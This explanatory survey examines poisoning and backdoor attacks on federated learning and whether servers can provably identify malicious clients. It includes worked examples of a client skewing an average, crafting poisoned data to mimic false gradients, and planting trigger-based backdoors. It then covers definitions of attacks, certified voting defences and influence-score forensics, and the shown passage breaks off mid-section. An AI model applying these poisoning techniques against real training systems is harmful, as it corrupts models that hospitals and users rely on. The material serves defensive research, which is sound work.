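# Defining poisoning attacks in federated learning, and whether malicious clients can be provably identified from their updates

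## Federated learning and what the server can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not want to share. Each party, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting update to a central server, which combines the updates. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) lists three uses: next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri, and credit-risk prediction at WeBank.

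The arrangement keeps the clients' data private, but it also prevents the server from checking the data. A client can therefore corrupt the shared model by sending a bad update, which researchers call poisoning. Several groups have published theorems showing that the server can identify exactly which clients are responsible from the updates alone. How much such a theorem establishes depends on its definition of an attack and its assumptions about honest clients.

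### One training round

Training runs in rounds. Let $w_t$ be the parameters of the shared (global) model at the start of round $t$. A round goes as follows, in the notation of *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024).

1. The server sends $w_t$ to all clients, or to a selection of them.
2. Client $i$ trains on its own data, starting from $w_t$, and arrives at a local model $w_t^{(i)}$.
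3. The client sends back its update, the difference $g_t^{(i)} = w_t^{(i)} - w_t$.
4. The server combines the updates and takes a step of size $\alpha_t$: $w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_t \cdot \mathrm{Agg}(g_t^{(1)}, \dots, g_t^{(n)})$.

In FedAvg, the most common version, Agg is simply the average, often with more weight for clients that hold more data.

Suppose five clients train a model with a single parameter, and their updates in one round are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The average is 1.0, so with a step size of 1 the parameter rises by 1.0. If the fifth client is malicious and wants the parameter to fall by 1.0, it can add up the other four updates, which total 3.8, and send 5 × (−1.0) − 3.8 = −8.8. The average is then −1.0. The same calculation works for any target, so one compromised client can move a plain average arbitrarily far, as *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust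 Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) points out. A real attacker may have to guess the other updates, but averaging divides any error in their estimated total by the number of clients.

Using the median reduces the effect of the attack. The median of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and −8.8 is 0.9, compared with 1.0 without the attack. Rules like this are called robust aggregation rules.

### What reaches the server

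*FLTrust* (2020) is a defence in which the server compares each client's update with one it computes itself. As is typical in this literature, the server has access to the global model and every participating client's update in each round, but not to the clients' training data or the number of malicious clients.

Some deployments use secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that lets the server learn the sum of the updates without learning any single one. A rule that inspects clients one at a time then cannot be applied. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes a general tension between privacy and filtering clients, and cites FedGT, a method that looks for malicious clients by testing them in groups. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 software platforms.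 Five of the nine from industry list no secure aggregation, so the server can often examine individual updates. Only three of the 14 list any defence against poisoning.

The server does not always receive updates from every client. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other small devices, from a few thousand to billions, and the server picks a tiny fraction of them each round. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are institutions such as banks or hospitals, at most a hundred or so, and all of them take part in every round.

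### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

In data poisoning, a client corrupts its training data, for example by relabeling pictures of cats as dogs, and then runs the training algorithm as instructed. In model poisoning, the client alters the update itself, for example by reversing its sign or, as in the average above, by choosing its value directly. Some attacks combine the two.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) observe in *FLCert* that a model poisoner can achieve anything a data poisoner can, because it can submit the same update directly. The reverse does not hold. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No choice of data will produce a gradient of 7, but a client that writes its own update can send one. Model poisoning is harder to carry out, though, because the attacker must break into the device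 and tamper with its software. Data poisoning can't be detected by looking for departures from the algorithm, because a data poisoner follows the algorithm.

Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack makes the model perform worse on inputs in general. A targeted attack makes the model give certain inputs, the target inputs, a label the attacker has chosen, the target label, and leaves it accurate on other inputs. The target inputs may be a few specific examples or any input that contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. A targeted attack that uses a trigger is called a backdoor.

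Untargeted attacks can cause an obvious drop in accuracy. Fang and colleagues raised the error rate of a digit classifier from 11% to 75%, even though the server used Krum, a robust rule that keeps only the client model closest to its neighbours. An operator with no benchmark might still miss a loss of a few points. Targeted attacks may not reduce accuracy at all. Jia and colleagues used plain averaging to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Without an attack, it classified 83.7% of test images correctly. When 20 of the 100 clients ran an attack called ALIE ("a little is enough"), it classified 84.3% correctly but gave the attacker's label to 95.6% of the images carrying the trigger.

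### Clients whose data differ

Benign clients also send different updates, because they hold different data. Hospitals are the usual example. Chen and colleagues note that large hospitals have more patients and misdiagnose less often than small ones, and that people with different diseases choose different hospitals. *FedAgain* (2026), a paper on recognising kidney stones, mentions hospitals that specialise in rare conditions. If a cancer centre and a children's clinic train a shared diagnostic model in good faith, their updates will pull it in different directions. A lone specialist hospital among general ones may look very unusual to a server that sees only updates.

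Researchers call these differences heterogeneity, or call the data non-iid (not independent and identically distributed across clients). To simulate them, Jia and colleagues use a method from earlier work. They randomly split the clients into $C$ groups, one for each of the $C$ classes. A training example of class $y$ goes to group $y$ with probability $\rho$, and to each of the other groups with probability $(1-\rho)/(C-1)$. Within the group, every client is equally likely to get it.

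With ten classes, $\rho = 0.1$ spreads each class evenly across the groups, which is the iid case, and $\rho = 1$ gives each client a single class. The usual setting is 0.5. If MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, is divided among 100 clients at this setting, each client holds about 600 images. A client in the group for the digit 5 has about 300 fives, while a client in any other group has about 33.

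This is a mild version of a specialist hospital, since every client has about the same amount of data and ten clients share each speciality. The other standard method draws the mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, and a smaller parameter makes the mixes more lopsided. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that around half used iid data, which leaves out these differences between clients and makes defence easier.

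### Three kinds of guarantee

"Provably secure" can mean several things in this field. In *FLTrust*, it means that a theorem bounds the distance between the learned parameters and the best attainable ones, for any number of malicious clients, under assumptions that include iid data. Such a bound does not determine what the model will predict, because a very small change in the parameters can change the predicted label of an input close to the border between two labels.

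Other theorems limit how much malicious clients can affect a system's predictions. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, train many models, each on a random subset of the clients, and combine the models' predictions on each input by vote. With 20 malicious clients out of 1,000, they certify an accuracy of 88% on MNIST, meaning that no attack by those 20 can push accuracy below 88%. In one variant of FLCert, the successor to this method, the server sorts the clients into disjoint groups by a hash of their user IDs and trains one model per group, so a malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model.

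Suppose there are 500 such models, and for some image 300 of them vote "3" and 150 vote "8". A corrupted model can at most switch its vote from "3" to "8", which narrows the lead by two. Seventy-four malicious clients therefore leave "3" ahead by 226 to 224 at worst. With 500 groups and 1,000 clients, 100 of them malicious, Cao and colleagues certify an accuracy of 81% on MNIST.

An identification guarantee bounds how often the server accuses benign clients and how often it misses malicious ones. Neither of the guarantees above does this. In the example with five clients, the median would still have been 0.9 if the malicious client had sent 0.8 instead of −8.8. The limit on the damage would still hold, but an honest client also sent 0.8, so the server could not tell from the values which of the two was malicious.

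The vote is hardly more informative. Some of the 150 models that predicted "8" may be corrupt, and others may come from benign clients with too little data to train a good model, but "3" wins either way. Even if the server learned that a particular model was corrupt, it could only narrow the source to about two clients, since 1,000 clients are divided into 500 groups. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the mimic attack, which exploits this kind of ambiguity. A malicious client sends a copy of a benign client's update, which gives that client's data undue weight in the model, and the server cannot distinguish the copy from an honest contribution.

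Identifying malicious clients does not provide the other guarantees either. The method of Jia and colleagues runs after deployment, once someone has found a misclassified target input. It therefore does not prevent that error, and the server has to retrain the model without the clients flagged as malicious.

### Error rates when malicious clients are rare

The false positive rate is the share of benign clients that a method wrongly flags as malicious, and the false negative rate is the share of malicious clients that it misses. Jia and colleagues tested their method on five datasets with three attacks each. The false positive rate was zero or close to it in most of the fifteen cases and around 3% in four. With 80 benign clients and 20 malicious ones, a 3% rate means that the method wrongly flags two or three clients and correctly flags about twenty, which seems tolerable.

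False accusations are a bigger problem when malicious clients are scarce. If only a few of a million clients are malicious, a method that catches them all but wrongly accuses 3% of the benign ones will accuse nearly 30,000 benign clients.

| Share of clients that are malicious | Malicious clients accused | Benign clients accused | Share of the accused that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200,000 | 24,000 | 89% |
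| 10% | 100,000 | 27,000 | 79% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 29,700 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 29,970 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,997 | 0.3% |

If 0.1% of clients are malicious, a 3% false positive rate means that about thirty benign clients are accused for every malicious one. Reducing that ratio to one to one would require a false positive rate of roughly 0.1%. An experiment with 80 benign clients cannot establish a rate that low, because a single wrongful accusation among 80 is already 1.25%. Even if the true rate were 3% and applied to each client independently, about one run in eleven would produce no wrongful accusations.

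The 3% figure comes from tests in which 20% of the clients were malicious, and it might be higher or lower when only a few are. Jia and colleagues did not test shares below 10% because they considered attacks by fewer clients ineffective.

Estimates differ on which row of the table is realistic. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, put the plausible maximum for cross-device systems at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Gboard has around a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of the clients would control 250 million phones. At their estimate of 25 dollars per device, buying those would cost more than six billion dollars. Chen and colleagues settle on 1% to 10%. Part of the gap is probably due to scale, because they simulate 100 clients, so a single client is already 1%. Chen and colleagues agree that the usual assumptions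 are too generous to the attacker. They calculate that if the server picks ten clients out of 100 at random each round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four of the ten.

Experimental setups have changed little. Khan and colleagues call 20% malicious clients a common benchmark and use it themselves, and *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) uses the same share. Only 24% of the papers Khan and colleagues surveyed test the cross-device setting.

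The evidence is mixed on whether rare attackers do enough harm to be worth identifying. Under plain averaging, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy on a handwriting dataset from 83.4% to 81.4%, and that model poisoning by 0.01% lowered it to 73.4%. They read the results as a sign of robustness. That is a fair response to the claim that a single malicious client ruins everything, because a server that picks 50 clients per round will select an attacker who is one client in 10,000 in only about one round out of 200. But a ten-point loss from so few clients is not negligible. With robust aggregation, the loss stayed below one point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. All of these attacks were untargeted, so the results don't show what a few clients could do with a backdoor.

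False positives are less of a problem when the clients are institutions. If one hospital in a network of twenty is malicious, it makes up 5% of the clients, and a false positive rate of 3% would wrongly flag about 0.6 honest hospitals on average. Shejwalkar and colleagues doubt that model poisoning is a major risk in such networks, where contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

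## What counts as a poisoning attack

Counting false positives requires knowing which clients are malicious. Papers on federated learning define a malicious client by one of four criteria: whether it broke the protocol, who chose its data, what happened to the model, or how its updates changed the loss compared with other clients' updates. A client often counts as malicious under one definition but not another, and different theorems hold under different definitions.

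### Four definitions

The protocol definition comes from distributed computing, where a component that can fail in arbitrary ways is called Byzantine. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) gives a current version. An honest client runs the prescribed algorithm on its own data and sends the result. A Byzantine client can send any vector, coordinate with other Byzantine clients, and see everything that the honest clients and the server exchange. This definition describes what a client is free to do, so a Byzantine client that behaves well for a round is still Byzantine. Judging a particular client means asking whether it sent what the algorithm would have produced from its data.

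A guarantee against Byzantine clients holds against every attack because it assumes nothing about what they send. For the same reason, the protocol definition doesn't specify any feature of an update that the server could use to detect an attack. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks whose updates are designed to look ordinary, such as Min-Max, which limits how far a malicious update may lie from any benign one. The protocol definition suits theorems that limit damage or guarantee predictions, but it supports identification only if the server can check the client's computation.

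The contamination definition comes from robust statistics. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) sets out the classical form, in which a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the data comes from a known distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and an adversary chooses the remaining share $\varepsilon$. In the federated version of Boudou and colleagues, an adversary who knows the honest clients' distributions chooses the poisoned client's dataset before training, and the client then follows the algorithm exactly.

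The adversary may control all of a client's data or only some of it. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, study a system in which $f$ of $n$ clients have entirely corrupt data and, in addition, $b$ of every client's $m$ examples may be corrupt. For a broad class of loss functions, the best achievable training error is of the order

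$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{f\,\zeta^2}{n} + \frac{b\,\sigma^2}{m}\right).$$

Here $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ from one another, $\sigma^2$ how much gradients vary within one client's data, and $\mu$ how quickly the loss rises away from its minimum. Heterogeneity between clients, $\zeta^2$, appears only in the first term. So when clients differ a lot, an adversary does more harm by completely corrupting one client in ten than by corrupting a tenth of every client's data.

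Strong theorems can be proved about contaminated data, including about which data are out of place, but only to the extent that the distribution of the clean data is known. Khaddaj and colleagues note that the classical proofs assume, for example, that the data are near-Gaussian, and that there is hardly any formal description of how images are distributed.

Khaddaj and colleagues also give an exact definition by effect on the model. Let $S$ be a clean training set and $S'$ a set of inputs the attacker cares about. Let $\tau$ be the operation that inserts the trigger and changes the label to the target label. The attacker replaces part of $S$ with triggered examples $P$ and leaves the rest, $S_C$, alone. Write $\mathrm{Perf}(A \to B)$ for the average performance on $B$ of a model trained on $A$. A backdoor attack has two properties:

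- Effectiveness: $\mathrm{Perf}(S_C \cup P \to \tau(S'))$ is large, so the model gives triggered inputs the target label.
- Imperceptibility: $\mathrm{Perf}(S_C \cup P \to S') \approx \mathrm{Perf}(S \to S')$, so the model does about as well on clean inputs as it would have without the attack.

This is the natural definition for testing whether a model is compromised. It excludes untargeted attacks, which damage clean accuracy, although the boundary is not sharp. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey, gives the example of an attack that ruins accuracy for everyone except a small group of clients, which starts to resemble a targeted attack. The definition also applies to a model and a training set, not to individual clients. Retraining without each client in turn can fail to show who is responsible. If two clients plant the same backdoor and either is enough,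 removing one leaves the backdoor in place, so the test identifies neither.

The loss definition, from Jia and colleagues, compares clients' updates at every check point, meaning a training round whose global model and client updates the server has stored. It uses a target input with its target label, and a non-target input for which that label is correct. At each check point, applying a malicious client's update alone must leave the loss on the target input no higher, and the loss on the non-target input no lower, than applying any benign client's update alone. Because this condition concerns individual updates, it can serve as the premise of an identification theorem. The definition assumes that the clients are already sorted into malicious and benign groups and states how the groups must differ, so a proof that rests on it covers only attacks in which they do differ that way.

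### Six test cases

Suppose hospitals train a classifier for scans, and an attacker wants it to label any scan with a small white square in the corner "healthy". Six example clients illustrate where the definitions of a poisoning attack differ.

| Client | Broke the protocol? | Contaminated data? | Backdoor in the model? | Fits the loss condition for malicious clients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare data: a screening centre whose scans are nearly all healthy | No | No, unless all clients must share one distribution | Rarely | No: it also lowers the loss on ordinary healthy scans |
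| Wrong labels: a clinic that overlooks many tumours | No | No, since no adversary chose the labels | Only if the errors follow a visible pattern | Only if the errors centre on scans like the target |
| Bug: software that reverses the sign of every update | Yes | No | No, the damage is general | Yes, by accident |
| Data poisoner: adds squares to its scans, relabels them "healthy", then trains as instructed | No | Yes | Yes, if enough of the poison survives averaging | Yes, if it outdoes every benign client at every check point |
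| Copier: sends another hospital's update as its own | Yes | In effect, since one hospital's data count twice | No | Only as a tie with the hospital it copies |
| Occasional attacker: acts as the data poisoner in one round out of five | Only if the protocol fixes the dataset in advance | Yes, in those rounds | Yes, if it attacks often enough | No |

The screening centre is innocent by any ordinary standard, but the classical contamination definition assumes that all clean data come from one distribution. A hospital with a different patient mix falls outside that distribution, so a proof using this definition has to count it within the adversary's share. Giving every honest client its own distribution solves this, but the server then has much less basis for calling any dataset abnormal. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) gives the example of a client with a cheap camera,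 whose images are poor but include some classes that nobody else has photographed, so excluding the client would lose useful data.

The clinic with wrong labels is harder to classify. If someone had chosen the same labels on purpose, the same dataset would count as contaminated, so the classification depends on intent, which the data doesn't show. The clinic could even create a working backdoor by accident. If its scanner prints a small mark on every image and its staff overlook tumours, the model may learn that the mark means "healthy". Khaddaj and colleagues point out that patterns already present in honest data can act as triggers.

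A bug that reverses the sign of a client's updates counts as an attack under the protocol definition, partly because the term Byzantine was meant to cover faulty machines as well as hostile ones. It also fits the loss condition. Jia and colleagues suppose that a benign update does not lower the loss on the target input and does not raise it on the non-target input. If the step is small, reversing the sign of such an update has the opposite effect on both losses, which is how they characterise a malicious update. An operator would also want to find this client, but to repair it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* classes bugs and noisy labels as non-malicious failures, and says that methods designed for the worst attacks should cope with them as well. That is reasonable if the aim is to limit damage, but a guarantee to identify malicious clients is wrong if it counts this client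 as one.

The copier, a client that sends another hospital's update as its own, breaks the protocol because the update does not come from its own data. But the other hospital computed that update honestly, and the copier plants no backdoor. The copier can meet the loss condition only if the copied hospital's loss is already at the malicious end of the benign clients' range, and even then the two have identical losses.

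An attack carried out only in some rounds can count as poisoning by its effect on the model but not by the loss condition. Jia and colleagues tested such attacks on CIFAR-10. Attackers who struck in every round got the target label for 68.2% of triggered images, and those who struck in every fifth round got it for 73.0%. The second attack is at least as serious in its effect on the model, but it fails the loss condition because the malicious clients send honest updates in the four rounds between attacks. With one attack every ten rounds, the success rate fell to 11.6%, which leaves little of a backdoor.

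### Intent

Most people would say that intent separates a careless clinic from a data poisoner, and some formal definitions start there. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who optimises updates for a chosen objective, within a limit that keeps the updates inconspicuous. Jia and colleagues start their definition with the aims of malicious and benign clients, then replace those aims with inequalities.

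A definition of poisoning that can be checked from updates alone cannot depend on intent. Suppose two clinics send identical updates in every round, one because its staff make mistakes and the other because its staff falsify labels. Any rule that uses only the updates must classify both clinics the same way, so it either flags an honest clinic or misses an attacker. *FOCUS* (2020), which proposes a method for scoring the quality of clients' labels, leaves open how to tell clients who fake labels from clients who find labelling difficult, and notes that the answer affects how to treat them. Updates alone can help distinguish the two only to the extent that faked errors differ statistically from honest ones.

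In some applications, it isn't clear what an honest error would be. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) discusses content moderation, where users disagree about which words are abusive. A user who submits slanted data can always say it reflects a sincere opinion. A server that discards such users as outliers may be discarding a minority's views, which Farhadkhani and colleagues consider potentially unethical.

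A description of the attacks a theorem is meant to cover can therefore include intent, but the proof has to use a measurable substitute. An accusation is only as reliable as the link between that substitute and intent. Establishing intent itself requires evidence beyond the updates, such as device logs or how the clinic labels its scans.

### When poisoned data can do the work of false updates

A data poisoner can be as dangerous as a client that can send anything, even though it obeys the protocol. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* conjectured in 2019 that altering updates is provably stronger than altering data, but reported no known formal result. Three years later, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that the two are equally strong for one class of systems.

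Their setting is personalised federated learning. Each client $n$ keeps a local model $\theta_n$ that fits its own dataset $\mathcal{D}_n$, and a penalty pulls the local models towards a shared global model $\rho$. The system minimises

$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, \mathcal{D}_n) + \sum_n \mathcal{R}(\rho, \theta_n),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_n$ is the client's loss and $\mathcal{R}$ is the penalty, for instance $\lambda\|\rho-\theta_n\|^2$. In each round, a client reports the gradient of its penalty with respect to $\rho$, and the server moves $\rho$ against the sum of these gradients.

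The theorem requires that each client's loss is convex, the learning rate is constant, the penalty is one of three standard distance functions, and the attack converges, meaning that the false gradients approach a limit. It also requires the system to be "locally PAC*" (adapted from "probably approximately correct" in learning theory). This means that a client who supplies enough honest data ends up, with high probability, with nearly the local model that generated those data, whatever the other clients supply. Linear and logistic regression satisfy this condition.

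Under these conditions, a converging gradient attack can bring the global model to a chosen target $\theta^\dagger$ if and only if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, some dataset brings ordinary training to within $\varepsilon$ of $\theta^\dagger$.

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) observes that an attacker can turn data poisoning into a gradient attack without any of these conditions, by sending the gradients of the poisoned data.

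The other direction takes two steps. First, the attacker looks for a fixed local model $\theta^\spadesuit$ whose penalty gradient matches the limit $g^\infty$ of the false gradients. For the squared penalty, this model is $\theta^\spadesuit = \theta^\dagger - g^\infty/(2\lambda)$. Second, the attacker builds a dataset by drawing many random queries and labelling them with $\theta^\spadesuit$. Since the system is locally PAC*, training on this dataset produces a local model close to $\theta^\spadesuit$, and the global model then settles close to the target.

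In a system with one parameter and $\lambda = \tfrac12$, for example, each client's gradient is $\rho - \theta_n$. Suppose nine honest clients have so much data that their local models stay at 0, and an attacker wants the global model to be 1. At $\rho = 1$ the honest gradients add up to 9, so a gradient attacker can hold the model there by sending −9 every round. The matching local model is $1 - (-9) = 10$, and the average of nine zeros and a ten is 1. A data poisoner gets the same result by submitting many examples in which the answer is ten times the query.

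In linear regression, a single crafted example is enough for the attack, but its query has to grow in proportion to the number of users $N$ and its answer in proportion to $N^2$, which a basic outlier check could catch. The attacker can avoid this by spreading the attack over roughly $N^2$ examples with queries of ordinary size. Farhadkhani and colleagues also ran an attack on MNIST that aimed to make the model label every digit as the next one up. Against 60,000 honestly labelled images, 2,000 crafted ones were enough for an effective attack.

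In this setting, attackers can do about as much harm by contaminating their data as by breaking the protocol. A server that detected every false gradient would gain little, since the attacker could switch to poisoned data and reach almost the same model. Known limits on defences against Byzantine clients also apply to data poisoning. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that if $F$ of $N$ users poison their data, no algorithm can guarantee an error below $F/(N-F)$ times the largest disagreement between honest users' preferred models. For 20 poisoners among 100 users, that is a quarter of the disagreement.

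Deep neural networks generally fail the locally PAC* condition, so the equivalence doesn't extend to them. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not its function, which means a client's "preferred model" is not well defined. The theory still applies to training only the last layer of a network, with the other layers fixed. Boudou and colleagues add that the 2022 proof concerns ordinary training without a robust aggregation rule.

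With robust aggregation, whether data poisoning is as harmful as Byzantine behaviour depends on what one measures. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed in 2024 that the two threats are again comparable for training error, because a method that tolerates Byzantine clients reaches the best error order possible against data poisoning alone. Boudou and colleagues found that the threats differ in their effect on generalisation, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. They studied a robust rule that averages the $n-f$ updates that agree best, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ the number of malicious ones, and asked how much the final model can change when a single honest training example changes. Data poisoning adds instability of order $f/(n-f)$. When at least a third of the clients are malicious, Byzantine behaviour can add instability of at least order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$.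 With 7 malicious clients out of 15, these expressions are about 0.9 and 2.6, ignoring constants.

The gap arises because Byzantine clients can react during training. In the proof, they watch the traffic and change their messages as soon as one honest example changes. A data poisoner fixes its dataset before training, and the loss function limits the size of its gradients. When fewer than a third of the clients are malicious, the proof no longer establishes a difference in order, though in simulations with 15 clients Byzantine behaviour still did more harm than data poisoning.

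Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, started from a malicious gradient and searched for images whose gradient came as close to it as possible. On CIFAR-10, this could reduce a neural network to random guessing, in the case most favourable to the attacker with only 1% of the data poisoned. The poisoned images were generally less effective than the gradients they imitated. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values to adjust and a typical network has far more parameters, so many gradients have no matching image. The attacker also recomputed the poison at every step of training. Boudou and colleagues require a poisoner to fix its data in advance, so by their definition this attacker would be Byzantine. Disagreement over the strength of data poisoning is partly about whether the attacker may change the data during training.

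The choice of definition also affects which defence a server should use. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, study clients that have wrong labels but follow the algorithm exactly, such as email users who mark spam as legitimate. Against such clients, plain averaging has a better error bound than the leading robust rules if honest clients' data differ enough. The result assumes that poisoned gradients stay within a bounded distance of the honest average, which is plausible for wrong labels but false for Byzantine clients. Plain averaging is fragile when a client can send −8.8 in place of 1.2, but a client that can only mislabel its own email may be unable to send such a number.

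### A guarantee without accusations

A theorem can cover all of these behaviours if it does not have to identify the malicious clients. The voting method that Cao and colleagues published in 2021 allows for malicious clients tampering with their data and updates in any way, in any round. In its exact form, the server trains a separate model on each possible subset of $k$ clients out of $n$.

Suppose six hospitals take part and $k = 2$. Each of the 15 possible pairs of hospitals has its own model. For some scan, 13 models vote "tumour" and 2 vote "healthy". If one hospital is malicious, it can influence only the five models whose pairs include it. Even if all five switch to "healthy", "tumour" still wins by 8 votes to 7. Two malicious hospitals can influence nine models, enough for "healthy" to win by 11 votes to 4. The certified number for this scan is therefore one.

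In general, let $p_y$ be the share of models that vote for the winning label and $p_z$ the share that vote for the runner-up. When $m$ clients are malicious, the share of subsets that contain none of them is $\binom{n-m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Every other model may switch from the winner to the runner-up, which costs the lead two votes each time. The prediction is safe as long as

$$p_y - p_z > 2 - 2\,\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

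For the scan, the left side is 11/15, or 0.73. The right side is 0.67 with one malicious hospital and 1.2 with two. The certified number is the largest $m$ that satisfies the inequality, which is one for this scan and differs from input to input. Cao and colleagues prove that no higher number is possible without assumptions about how the individual models are trained.

One experiment used motion data from the smartphones of 30 people, with one model for each of the 435 possible pairs. Certified accuracy reached zero at nine malicious clients, because nine clients leave only 210 pairs untouched, fewer than half, and so could overturn even a unanimous vote. With 1,000 clients and subsets of ten, there are too many subsets to train a model on each. The server instead trains a random sample of models, 500 in the main experiment, and the certificates hold with 99.9% confidence. The method reduces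 accuracy somewhat when nobody attacks, because each model learns from few clients. Larger subsets make better models, but more of them include a malicious client.

The theorem applies equally to all six test cases. The screening centre, the buggy client and the copier each count as one client whose contribution could have been anything, so the server does not need to decide which of them is an attacker. The argument also holds if the attacker was there from the start. Suppose one of the six hospitals was already malicious when the server saw 13 votes to 2. Making that hospital honest could change at most five votes, so "tumour" would still have won.

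Because the subsets overlap, the votes contain slightly more information about individual clients than with FLCert's separate groups. If the result were 8 to 7, the server might notice that all five models trained with a particular hospital had voted "healthy". But a screening centre with almost no tumours in its data could produce the same pattern.

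## A definition by loss, and the theorems that follow from it

The loss definition comes from FLForensics, Jia and colleagues' method for tracing malicious clients after someone has found a misclassified target input. The server uses the global models and client updates from its check points to estimate how much each client contributed to that mistake, then labels clients malicious if their contributions fit an attack. In the version presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Jia and colleagues claim to show theoretically that the method accurately distinguishes malicious from benign clients under a formal definition of poisoning. The theorems concern the order of the clients' scores, and most of the difficulties arise in using that order to identify malicious clients accurately.

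### Dividing a fall in loss among clients

Let $x$ be the target input and $y$ the target label. The cross-entropy loss $\ell(x,y;w)$ is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model $w$ assigns to $y$ given $x$. If a model assigns a 5% probability to "healthy" for a scan with a white square, its loss on that scan and label is 3.0. At 95%, the loss is 0.05. A successful backdoor attack lowers this loss during training, and the influence score divides the decrease among the clients.

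A small change in the parameters changes the loss by roughly the gradient times the change:

$$\ell(x,y;w_{t+1}) \approx \ell(x,y;w_t) + \nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)^\top (w_{t+1}-w_t).$$

Adding this up over all $R$ rounds cancels the losses in between and leaves the total fall:

$$\ell(x,y;w_0)-\ell(x,y;w_R) \approx -\sum_{t=0}^{R-1} \nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)^\top (w_{t+1}-w_t).$$

Jia and colleagues then replace the real change in the model, $w_{t+1}-w_t$, with the change that client $i$ would have caused on its own, $\alpha_t g_t^{(i)}$. They add up the results over the set of check points $\Omega$, skipping rounds in which the client was not among the participants $C_t$:

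$$s_i = -\sum_{t\in\Omega,\; i\in C_t} \alpha_t\, \nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)^\top g_t^{(i)}.$$

A positive score means that the client's updates pushed the model towards the attacker's label on this input. If the server takes a plain average, stores every round and receives updates from every client, the average of the scores equals the estimated fall in loss. With a robust aggregation rule, the scores track the fall in loss less closely, because each score measures what the client's update would have done by itself, whether or not the rule used it.

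The idea comes from work on individual training examples. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines the ideal influence of a training example as the total fall in a test example's loss during the steps that use the training example. These influences add up exactly to the fall in loss over all of training, but only if every step uses a single example. When a step uses a batch, there is no obvious way to divide its effect among the examples. The first-order approximation avoids this problem because it is linear, so a batch's effect is the average of the effects its examples' gradients would have separately. A round of federated learning poses the same problem of dividing a combined effect, with clients in place of examples.

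On a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the change in loss predicted by the approximation and the actual change over single training steps. A client's update combines several steps, which leaves more room for error. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Jia and colleagues, for example, a client makes one pass over about 500 images in batches of 64, which takes eight steps.

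*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that computing influence from only some rounds may also make the estimates less accurate. Jia and colleagues store every tenth round by default. Garima and colleagues got more information from checkpoints where the loss was falling fast than from the same number of evenly spaced ones, because gradients shrink once the loss flattens. A federated server would struggle to choose rounds this way, because it can track the general loss during training but not the loss on a target input that nobody has found yet.

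### Benign clients with many examples of the target label

The screening centre from the earlier examples, whose scans are nearly all healthy, also gets a high score because its updates push the model towards "healthy" on almost any scan, including one with a white square in the corner. Jia and colleagues call such clients Category I (here "label-rich") and all other benign clients Category II (here "other benign"). Judging clients by $s_i$ alone therefore flags label-rich clients as malicious. A variant of the method that used only $s_i$ wrongly flagged over 10% of benign clients on CIFAR-10.

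To separate them, the server computes another score with a non-target input $x'$, such as an ordinary healthy scan, and the same label $y$:

$$s'_i = -\sum_{t\in\Omega,\; i\in C_t} \alpha_t\, \nabla\ell(x',y;w_t)^\top g_t^{(i)}.$$

The screening centre makes "healthy" more likely on both scans, so both of its scores are high. A data poisoner who trains the model to associate the square with "healthy" has a high target score $s_i$ but should have a low non-target score $s'_i$, since the ordinary scan has no square. Other benign clients should have low scores on both.

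The server may not have a real healthy scan. By default, Jia and colleagues use random noise as the non-target input. They reason that a client with many examples of one label pushes the model towards that label whatever the input.

### From scores to accusations

With a pair of scores for each client, the server proceeds as follows.

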